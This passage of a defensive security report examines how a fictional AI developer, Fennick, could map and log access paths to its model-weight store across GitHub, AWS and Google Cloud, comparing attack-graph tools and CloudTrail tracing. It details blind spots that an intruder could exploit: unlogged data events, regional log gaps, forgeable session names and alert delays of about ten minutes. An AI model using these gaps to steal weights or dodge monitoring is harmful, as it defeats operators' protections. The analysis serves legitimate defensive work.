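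The joined edge can overstate access under a strict trust policy. Deployer's policy requires the production environment, the main branch and one exact commit of the deployment workflow. An engineer who ran a different workflow in the production environment would get a token that AWS rejects. If BloodHound drew an edge from the environment without accounting for the branch and commit, it would show a path that doesn't work.

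Fennick should also check that the GitHub and AWS data connect in BloodHound. The GitHub extension's documentation uses `AWSRole` for the AWS end of the edge, while AWSHound uses `AWS_Role` for its role nodes. If BloodHound treated these as different nodes, a path from GitHub would stop at the role before reaching the weights.

### One wildcard policy in five graphs

Suppose the deployer role's trust policy accepts `repo:fennick@48213/*`, which lets jobs in all forty Fennick repositories use the role. The table lists predictions of how five tools would draw this trust, based on their documentation and SpecterOps' descriptions, not on a test.

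| Tool | Likely result for deployer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prowler's cross-account query | No result | The whole GitHub route |
| Cartography's AWS data | At most, a link from deployer to the GitHub provider in Fennick's own account | The pattern and the repositories it admits |
| PMapper | Deployer and the AWS roles it can reach | Any starting point on GitHub |
| AWSHound alone | Deployer and the GitHub provider, probably with the pattern recorded as a condition | The forty repositories and the 150 people who can write to them |
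| BloodHound with GitHub and AWS data | Up to forty edges to deployer, with the 150 people behind them | Repositories that Fennick creates later |

Prowler, an open-source cloud security scanner, returns nothing because its query, *Cross-Account Role Trust for Privilege Escalation (STS-002)*, matches only roles that trust the whole of another AWS account. It would also miss a role that trusted one named role in an outside account. But the query excludes only the account being scanned, so it would list archiver if archiver trusted the whole training account. That is useful at Fennick, where a breach of the training account is one of the main dangers.

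PMapper, from the security company NCC Group, draws a graph of AWS users and roles. SpecterOps says PMapper simulates authorization, takes account of organization-level policies and draws edges between accounts. A GitHub repository is neither a user nor a role, so PMapper could help Fennick work out what deployer can do, but probably not who can gain access to it.

AWSHound's result is the easiest to misread because it shows only one provider node with one condition. An analyst has to understand the condition's pattern to realize that it covers 150 people, whereas the joined graph makes that number obvious.

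### Repositories that don't exist yet

The organization-wide pattern also matches repositories that don't exist yet. SpecterOps' reference doesn't explain how its GitHub edge handles patterns, but the edge can start only at a repository, branch or environment, not at an organization. The natural approach would be to draw one edge from each matching repository that exists when the tool runs.

That graph would soon be out of date. If Fennick collected data every Monday, a repository created on Tuesday could use deployer for six days before the graph showed it. The graph would also omit anyone who can create repositories but can't write to an existing one. If Fennick's GitHub organization had 400 members who could all create repositories, all 400 could get deployer, not just 150.

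A similar problem arises when a role trusts a whole AWS account. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) warns that such a trust policy can cover principals created after it was written.

A better graph would give the pattern its own node, perhaps labeled "any repository in Fennick's organization", with a traversable edge to deployer. Every existing repository and everyone who can create one would have an edge to this node. The graph would then include the path from a person who can create a repository to deployer, even before that person creates one.

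AWSHound already accounts for AWS roles that don't exist yet. If a principal can create a role, give it administrator permissions and assume it, AWSHound draws one traversable edge from that principal to the account and records in the edge's properties which policy allows each step. `GH_CanCreateBranch` similarly covers branches that nobody has created, so an edge for future repositories would fit the same model.

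A pattern node is even more useful for mistakes that give outsiders access. If the deployer role's policy had no subject condition, any GitHub user could assume the role. A tool that drew edges only from Fennick's known repositories would show the same forty edges for this policy as for the organization-wide pattern, even though this policy is much worse. The graph needs a placeholder node for "any GitHub user", with an edge to every role whose condition an outsider could satisfy.

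The graph should also keep trusted subjects that match no existing repository. Skverer found abandoned names that strangers could take over, and a tool that discards unmatched subjects would hide these names.

### Paths that AWS would block

Some conditions depend on facts that exist only when someone makes a request, such as the caller's network address or the claims in a token, so an offline tool can't determine whether a future request will satisfy them. AWSHound assumes the worst case, keeping permissions it can't rule out and ignoring denials it can't confirm. It also keeps the conditions on the edge for an analyst to read.

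If AWSHound had removed every edge with an external ID condition, it would have missed the path to the management account in SpecterOps' demonstration organization.

AWSHound can also produce false paths. The repository number exists only in a job's token, so AWSHound would probably ignore an organization-level rule that denies access to GitHub jobs from any repository other than 90577. The graph could then show other repositories reaching the weights account when AWS would refuse them.

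Prowler's graph doesn't record trust conditions, so its query lists roles that require an external ID together with roles that don't, and Prowler tells customers to review them by hand. That could be a lot of work, since Datadog's figures suggest that nearly all vendor roles require an external ID. Roles that require one can still be a risk, because an intruder inside the vendor's systems could use them.

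### Paths missing from the graph

AWSHound doesn't collect data about storage buckets unless the user asks for it, because this is usually the most resource-intensive part of a scan. With the default settings, Fennick's weights bucket wouldn't appear in the graph, so no path could lead to it. When bucket collection is on, AWSHound reads at most 1,000 objects in each bucket. That limit matters less, since the bucket's policy normally covers all the weight files.

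The encryption key is harder to handle because AWSHound draws one edge for permission to read a bucket and another for permission to decrypt with a key, so Fennick has to search for principals that have both. None of the key edges is traversable, because decrypting data doesn't give an attacker a new identity. This is reasonable for most purposes, but a path search alone won't show who can read encrypted weights.

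A search for principals that can both read a bucket and use its key can miss those in other accounts, because AWSHound evaluates key access only for principals in the key's own account. If Fennick let a role in the training account read the weights directly, by naming it in both the bucket policy and the key policy, AWSHound would draw the bucket edge but not the key edge. The search would then leave out the training role, even though that role could read every model.

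A key policy that names only archiver and server could also prevent the scanning role from reading it. AWSHound treats a key policy it can't read as allowing nothing, which can hide more attack paths. Fennick should let the scanning role read the key policy but not use the key. For principals in other accounts, Fennick should treat the bucket edge alone as a warning and check the key policy by hand. This should take a few minutes because only one key protects the weights.

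Other routes to the weights would be missing because AWSHound doesn't yet collect the relevant data.

| Route at Fennick | What the graph would lack |
|---|---|
| A toolkit job replaces a container image that training jobs run | AWS's image registry, which SpecterOps plans to add |
| Someone starts a workload in a cluster that can use an AWS role | The cluster's own accounts, permissions and workloads |
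| Someone on Google Cloud impersonates the service account that server trusts | Everything on the Google side |

Fennick could add some of these edges itself, because BloodHound accepts custom nodes and edges. The edges for the image route are most worth adding, because no policy shows the complete path.

An account can also appear safe because the scan failed to read it. When AWSHound can't enter one of an organization's accounts, it logs the failure and continues. Suppose Fennick kept the scanner's usual role out of the weights account as a precaution and forgot to create a narrower one. The scan would finish without reading that account. Fennick should check the log for skipped accounts before relying on an empty search result.

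### False paths or missed paths?

A large company can't check every edge by hand. One AWSHound scan of more than 500 accounts produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges. If a tool reports too many paths that don't work, analysts will probably stop reading its results. For a company's ordinary accounts, a tool that leaves out doubtful edges may therefore be more useful than one that includes them all.

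The weight store is different because so few principals should have access to it. Fennick expects to find archiver, server, deployer, a few administrators, and the people and jobs that can control them. It has time to investigate anything else. If a cautious search returned 60 possible paths and each took half an hour to check, the review would take 30 hours. That is little work compared with the harm of losing a model, and later reviews would need to cover only the changes.

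Fennick should therefore use strict edges for most of the company but include every doubtful edge that leads to the weight store. This advice is inferred from the store's value and size, because the tools' documentation covers ordinary cloud accounts, not AI developers' weights.

### Testing a tool's accuracy

SpecterOps says its commercial AWS product keeps false positives "near zero" when it looks for ways to become an administrator, but the announcement gives no measurements. The company is more cautious about AWSHound. It describes paths with unresolved conditions as hypothetical and asks users to report any they don't believe. Its comparison with other tools isn't a test either, and the company says it has not checked how thorough PMapper's policy evaluation is.

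Even a reliable false-positive rate would not measure how many paths a tool misses. AWSHound can find two paths planted in SpecterOps' demonstration organization, but customers also need to know which planted paths a tool fails to find. AWSHound might miss paths that depend on trust between two roles in the same account, for example, because its rule for that trust is stricter than AWS's explanation.

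Fennick could run its own test in a separate AWS organization that holds no real data. For each route it worries about, such as an organization-wide pattern, a vendor role, a key shared between accounts or a replaceable image, it could set up one working example and one version that a condition or denial should block. Fennick would learn more from counting the working routes the tool misses and the blocked routes it reports than from a vendor's general claim.

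To confirm the answers, Fennick could run a harmless job in each test repository and see whether AWS issues credentials. AWS also has a policy simulator, but each call covers only one action by one principal in one account, so it can check a single edge but not a chain that starts on GitHub and ends in the weights account.

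## Can a read of the weights be traced to the build job behind it?

An attack graph shows the routes that someone could take to the weights. After a theft, Fennick would need logs to work out which route the thief took. AWS, GitHub and Google each keep their own logs, and no single entry connects a weight file to a build job. An investigator has to start from the read and link one entry to the next until they reach the job.

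The chain from a toolkit job through publisher and launcher to archiver is a good test.

### Which reads does AWS record?

CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, divides requests into management events, such as policy changes and requests to assume a role, and data events, such as reads of stored objects. Customers have to turn on logging for data events and pay extra for it, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. By default, the log covers the last 90 days of changes to buckets but no requests for the objects inside them, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. With these defaults, Fennick could learn who changed the policy on the weights bucket last month, but not whether anyone then copied a model. Turning on data event logging after a theft would not recover the missing entries.

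AWS's *WKLD.07* advises customers to log data events for every bucket that holds sensitive or business-critical data. For a weight store, this costs almost nothing. In its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS charges €0.09869 per 100,000 data events delivered, plus storage. A program that fetches a terabyte in 100-megabyte pieces makes 10,000 requests, so logging the complete read costs about one cent. Logging a thousand such reads a month would cost about €10. Logging every bucket would be expensive, since logging ten billion small reads of training data a month would cost nearly €10,000. Fennick can avoid most of that cost by choosing which buckets and which kinds of request to log.

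Reading weights encrypted with a customer-managed key leaves a partial trace even without data events, because AWS ordinarily records decryption requests as management events. However, some customers filter out these events because there are so many, and one common bucket setting reduces the number of key requests so much that they no longer correspond to individual files.

### From the weight file back to the token

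| What happened | Log to search | What leads one step further back | Common break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone read a weight file as archiver | Data events in the weights account | Access key ID | Nobody turned on data events |
| Launcher assumed archiver | Management events in the weights account, with a second entry in the training account | `sharedEventID`, then launcher's access key ID | Another team or company holds the second entry |
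| Publisher assumed launcher | Management events in the training account, with a second entry in the build account | `sharedEventID`, then publisher's access key ID | The default 90 days have passed |
| A toolkit job exchanged its token for publisher's credentials | Management events in the build account | Subject, time and session name | The log doesn't cover the right region |
| GitHub ran the job | GitHub's audit log and the run's own log | (end of the trace) | Several jobs fit, or GitHub has deleted the log |

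The access key ID is the main link between a read of the weights and the build job behind it. When AWS issues temporary credentials, it logs their key ID but not the secret key, and later requests made with those credentials normally carry the same ID. Griggs writes in *Keep track of AWS user activity with SourceIdentity attribute* that following keys from role to role was historically the main way to attribute such activity.

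The second entry matters when a request crosses accounts. In AWS's sample entries, the one in the role owner's account shows little more than the caller's account number and an internal ID, while the one in the caller's own account shows the caller's name. Both entries contain the same `sharedEventID`. Fennick's weights team could therefore see that a caller in the training account assumed the archiver role, but might need the training team's log to learn that the caller was launcher.

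AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* warns that the key ID can also be missing or blank. The investigator then has to match the role, the session name and the time AWS issued the credentials. This usually works, but it fails if two sessions with the same name began in the same second.

Gaps in regional coverage are easier to overlook. trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo* explains that a token exchange through a regional AWS address appears in that region's log, so a company that collects logs from only one region can miss the exchange even though its searches seem to work. Trails that customers create in the AWS console cover all regions by default, but Fennick's older trails might not. Fennick should also send its logs to an account that deployer can't change, since someone using deployer might otherwise be able to delete the evidence.

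Even a complete chain of credentials can lead to the wrong job. If a toolkit job replaced a container image, the log would contain an ordinary training job reading the weights through archiver. The investigator would have to find which image that training job ran, which publisher session uploaded it, and which toolkit job held that session. This is possible only if Fennick records the hash of the image each training job ran.

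Similarly, if deployer opens the bucket to another role, the read traces back to whoever used that role, who may have no connection with GitHub. Fennick therefore has to find out both who read the file and who made the read possible. Policy changes in the management events show who made it possible.

### Which parts of the token reach the log?

AWS says the log entry for a token exchange can include the token's subject, so it advises customers to keep personal information out of the subject. The entry omits most of the token's other claims.

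| Claims in GitHub's token | Can AWS test them? | Do they reach CloudTrail? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer, audience and subject | Yes | Yes |
| Repository number, branch, environment, workflow reference, person who started the run | Yes | Only if the subject contains them |
| Run number, attempt, job number, token ID | No | Only if the subject contains them |

The strict trust policy for deployer checks the branch and the workflow's commit, but the log contains neither. An investigator can infer them if the policy was in force at the time, so Fennick should keep old versions of its trust policies.

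Provided nobody has stolen GitHub's key, the default subject proves that GitHub signed a token for a job in, for example, the infrastructure repository's production environment. It doesn't prove which run that was, who started it, or whether the job itself used the credentials afterwards. A subject in the older, name-only format also can't distinguish a repository from a later one that took over its name.

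In November 2025, GitHub added `check_run_id`, a token claim that identifies the exact job, so that services receiving a token could trace it to the job and machine behind it (GitHub, 2025). An internal service that stores the claim can do this, but AWS discards the claim.

Fennick might be able to get the job number into AWS's log by adding `check_run_id` to the subject template, because GitHub would then sign the number as part of the subject, which AWS logs. GitHub's published templates don't include this claim, so Fennick would have to test it first. The subject would also differ for every job, so deployer's trust policy would need `StringLike` with an asterisk after `check_run_id:`. The usual objections to wildcards are weaker here because the asterisk covers only a number that GitHub fills in, and the text before it is fixed. Entra's standard credentials require an exact subject, so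 they couldn't accept this format.

### Session names and source identity

A session name is a label that the caller gives when it requests a role. It appears in the log entries for the request and for later actions. GitHub's sample build definition for AWS uses the fixed name `samplerolesession`, which would make all of Fennick's runs look alike. A better definition would put the run number in the name.

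Putting the GitHub run number in the AWS session name helps trace reads by jobs that haven't been compromised, including reads made by mistake. But an intruder who controls the job can choose any session name, including one with the number of someone else's run. AWS can require a particular session name, but it can't compare the name with the run number in GitHub's token.

AWS has a second label, the source identity, which nobody can change after the caller sets it. It stays with the session through role chaining and appears in the log entries for later actions, so a read by archiver could carry a label that originated with the toolkit job. In an OIDC exchange, the label has to come from a dedicated claim inside the token, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*.

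Ideally, GitHub's token would carry the source identity as a claim, because the issuer would sign it and the job couldn't alter it. But GitHub's token reference lists no such claim, and custom properties can't supply one because GitHub adds its own prefix to their names. Fennick therefore can't set a source identity when a GitHub job exchanges its token directly with AWS.

The issuer sets the limit, not AWS. env0's *AWS Session Tags* (2023) describes how env0 added AWS's session-tag claim to its tokens to pass on details such as the project and the deployer's email address. Tags appear in the log entry for the token exchange, and an issuer can mark them to carry over to roles assumed later.

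A GitHub customer has two workarounds. One is catnekaise's arrangement with Amazon Cognito, which could include the run number among its session tags. AWS would then log a value that the job can't alter, but the subject it logged would probably be Cognito's identifier instead of GitHub's.

The other option is to set the source identity one step later, when the toolkit job uses publisher to assume launcher. The job can supply its run number, and launcher's trust policy can reject requests that lack a source identity. The run number would then appear in the records of archiver's reads. A full GitHub subject wouldn't work as the source identity, because AWS forbids colons and slashes and allows at most 64 characters.

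The job chooses its own source identity, so an intruder inside the job can set a false one. It is more useful against someone who takes over a session later, because that person can't change it. The caller's permission policy and the next role's trust policy must both allow `sts:SetSourceIdentity` when the roles are in different accounts, and AWS refuses the request if the new role doesn't have that permission. CloudTrail omits the source identity when an AWS service acts on someone's behalf, which could include CloudFormation changing a stack with its own service role.

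### Finding the GitHub run

Without a run number, Fennick has to match the exchange to a GitHub job by time. GitHub's sample token lasts five minutes, so if AWS logged an exchange at 14:03, the token could have come from any matching job running between 13:58 and 14:03. Only production jobs match Deployer's subject, and GitHub can be set to run these one at a time, which would usually leave one or two candidates. For the toolkit repository, where many people's jobs may share a subject, there could be dozens of candidates.

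GitHub's records then supply the commit, the person who started the run and the output of each step. GitHub normally keeps build logs for 90 days, which customers can extend for private repositories, and an organization's audit log for 180 days. If Fennick discovered a theft after a year, it might still have the subject in AWS but no record of what the job did. Anyone with write access to the repository can also delete a run's logs, so an intruder might remove them sooner.

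Fennick can continuously copy the audit log out of GitHub. AWS includes GitHub's audit-log streaming in its list of shared issuers, so the stream can sign in to AWS with OIDC tokens, as a build job does. The role it uses needs its own subject condition and should only be able to add files to the log bucket. The audit log doesn't contain the output of build steps, so Fennick would have to save that separately for jobs that can reach the weight store.

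Comparing the two sets of records can also expose a forged token. AWS would log a normal exchange, but GitHub would have no job to match it. Fennick could check automatically that every use of deployer has a matching production job. Deployments should be infrequent enough for Fennick to investigate every exception, though most would probably be delayed or missing logs.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra

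Google Cloud logs administrative changes by default, but it records reads of stored objects in its Data Access logs, which customers have to turn on for most services. The same logs record exchanges of outside tokens and requests to impersonate a service account. A Google customer who keeps the defaults can therefore have no record of either the token exchange or the read of the weights, while an AWS customer at least has a record of the exchange.

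With the right logs, the middle of the trace is easier on Google Cloud than on AWS. If a job has direct access to a bucket, the log entry for a read contains the federated subject. If the job impersonates a service account, the entry names that account and lists the identities that acted through it, in order, in the `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` field. One entry can therefore contain a chain that takes several joins to reconstruct on AWS. Fennick should test its own chain to check that the list goes all the way back to the GitHub job.

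Fennick also writes the mapping that creates Google's subject. Fennick could combine GitHub's subject with the run number, within Google's length limit, and grant access by another attribute, such as the repository number. Google's logs would then identify the run without relying on any value the job sets.

In Microsoft's cloud, Entra's sign-in logs record when an application signs in and which federated credential it used. A standard credential accepts only one subject, so an investigator can look up the subject from the credential. This is harder with a preview type of credential that accepts a pattern, because more than one subject can match it. Entra normally keeps these logs for 30 days on paid plans unless the customer exports them. Azure logs reads from storage only after the customer turns on a diagnostic setting.

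### Logs that someone else holds

If the monitoring vendor's role read a file, Fennick's log would contain the vendor's account number and a `sharedEventID`. The matching entry in the vendor's account would identify the server or employee. Fennick can ask the vendor to search for that ID, but the vendor may have deleted the entry or may not want to admit to a breach. It would be better for the contract to specify how long the vendor keeps these logs and how quickly it has to answer.

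AWS's newer form of vendor access, temporary delegated access, adds a field called `invokedByDelegate` with the vendor's account number to every action. The field distinguishes the vendor's actions from the customer's own, but it doesn't identify anyone inside the vendor, and it doesn't apply to ordinary roles like monitor.

Failed attempts are harder to see. When AWS refuses a cross-account request to assume a role, it doesn't log the refusal in the account that owns the role. An intruder at the vendor could try one Fennick role after another, and only the vendor would have a record of the failures.

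Access between the two clouds is easier to trace because Fennick controls both sides. When a serving machine on Google Cloud assumes the server role, AWS logs the service account's number but not the machine, so Fennick needs Google's logs or the network address to narrow down which machine it was. In the other direction, AWS's *Understanding token claims* lists a unique ID in each token that AWS signs for another cloud. That ID would allow an exact match if both clouds logged it. Otherwise, Fennick has to match entries by role and time.

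### Can an alert arrive in time?

Attribution can take weeks and still be useful, because it helps Fennick learn which route to close. To stop the theft, an alert has to arrive before the thief finishes copying the weights, which takes about 13 minutes for a terabyte at 10 gigabits a second. trackr.live's *The Missing sub Condition* notes that an alert about a token exchange always arrives after AWS has issued the credentials, and concludes that detection is only a backstop for a good trust policy.

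An alert on a new subject takes little effort and should rarely fire. It is mostly redundant, since AWS issues credentials only to subjects that the trust policy already admits. Its main use is to catch a policy that is too broad or that someone has loosened. It would miss hostile code inside an approved job, because the job's subject would look normal.

GitHub's numbered subjects cause false alarms for this rule. A filter that expects `repo:fennick/` will report Fennick's own jobs once their subjects begin with `repo:fennick@48213/`. One trackr.live article recommends reading the subject from the field in AWS's response, while the other recommends the user name because companies often trim response fields to save on log storage. AWS's sample entry has both, so Fennick can check both and raise an alarm if neither contains a subject. Fennick should also trigger the rule on purpose now and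 then, because staff may forget how to handle an alert that comes twice a year.

New network addresses are a poor signal for jobs on GitHub's machines, which use a large and changing set of addresses, but they work better for workloads that stay in one place. detection.fyi's *AWS AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity from Kubernetes SA and External ASN* contains a rule by the security company Elastic that detects when someone exchanges a Kubernetes token from outside Amazon's network. Elastic warns that company proxies and address-sharing gateways can also trigger the rule. At Fennick, training jobs should always reach archiver from the same few networks, so a session from anywhere else deserves an immediate response. An intruder who copies the weights from a training machine would pass this check.

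Another Elastic rule, in detection.fyi's *AWS STS Role Chaining*, flags the first time one role assumes another. Legitimate chaining triggers it too, which could be a nuisance across hundreds of accounts. The weights account has only a few expected role pairs, and the rule would have flagged the first time launcher assumed archiver, perhaps weeks before anyone abused it.

To help customers monitor the volume of data events, AWS (2025) now offers automatic alerts when these events depart from an account's normal pattern. AWS bases the normal pattern for management events on the past 28 days, according to its *Costs for Insights events*, and may use a similar period for data events. AWS (2025) also offers five-minute summaries of data events, which are easier to monitor than individual reads.

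Both features work less well for a weight store. A theft through the server might look like a release. Counting requests can also mislead, because a thief can fetch a very large file in a few requests. Fennick should instead add up the bytes transferred and compare each large transfer with its schedule of releases and training runs. AWS normally includes the byte counts in its log entries for object reads.

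Timing is the larger problem. If a summary covers five minutes and a rule runs every five minutes, as Elastic's Kubernetes rule does, the first alert could come ten minutes after copying began, plus any delay in delivering the log. A person would then have about three minutes to read it, decide it was real and cut off the session. Fennick would need an automatic response, such as blocking archiver whenever a large read has no matching training job. A false alarm would interrupt someone's work, but this seems acceptable because Fennick rarely reads complete models. Nobody seems to have published how often alerts like these catch real intruders, so Fennick would have to test them with staged copies of a worthless file of the same size.
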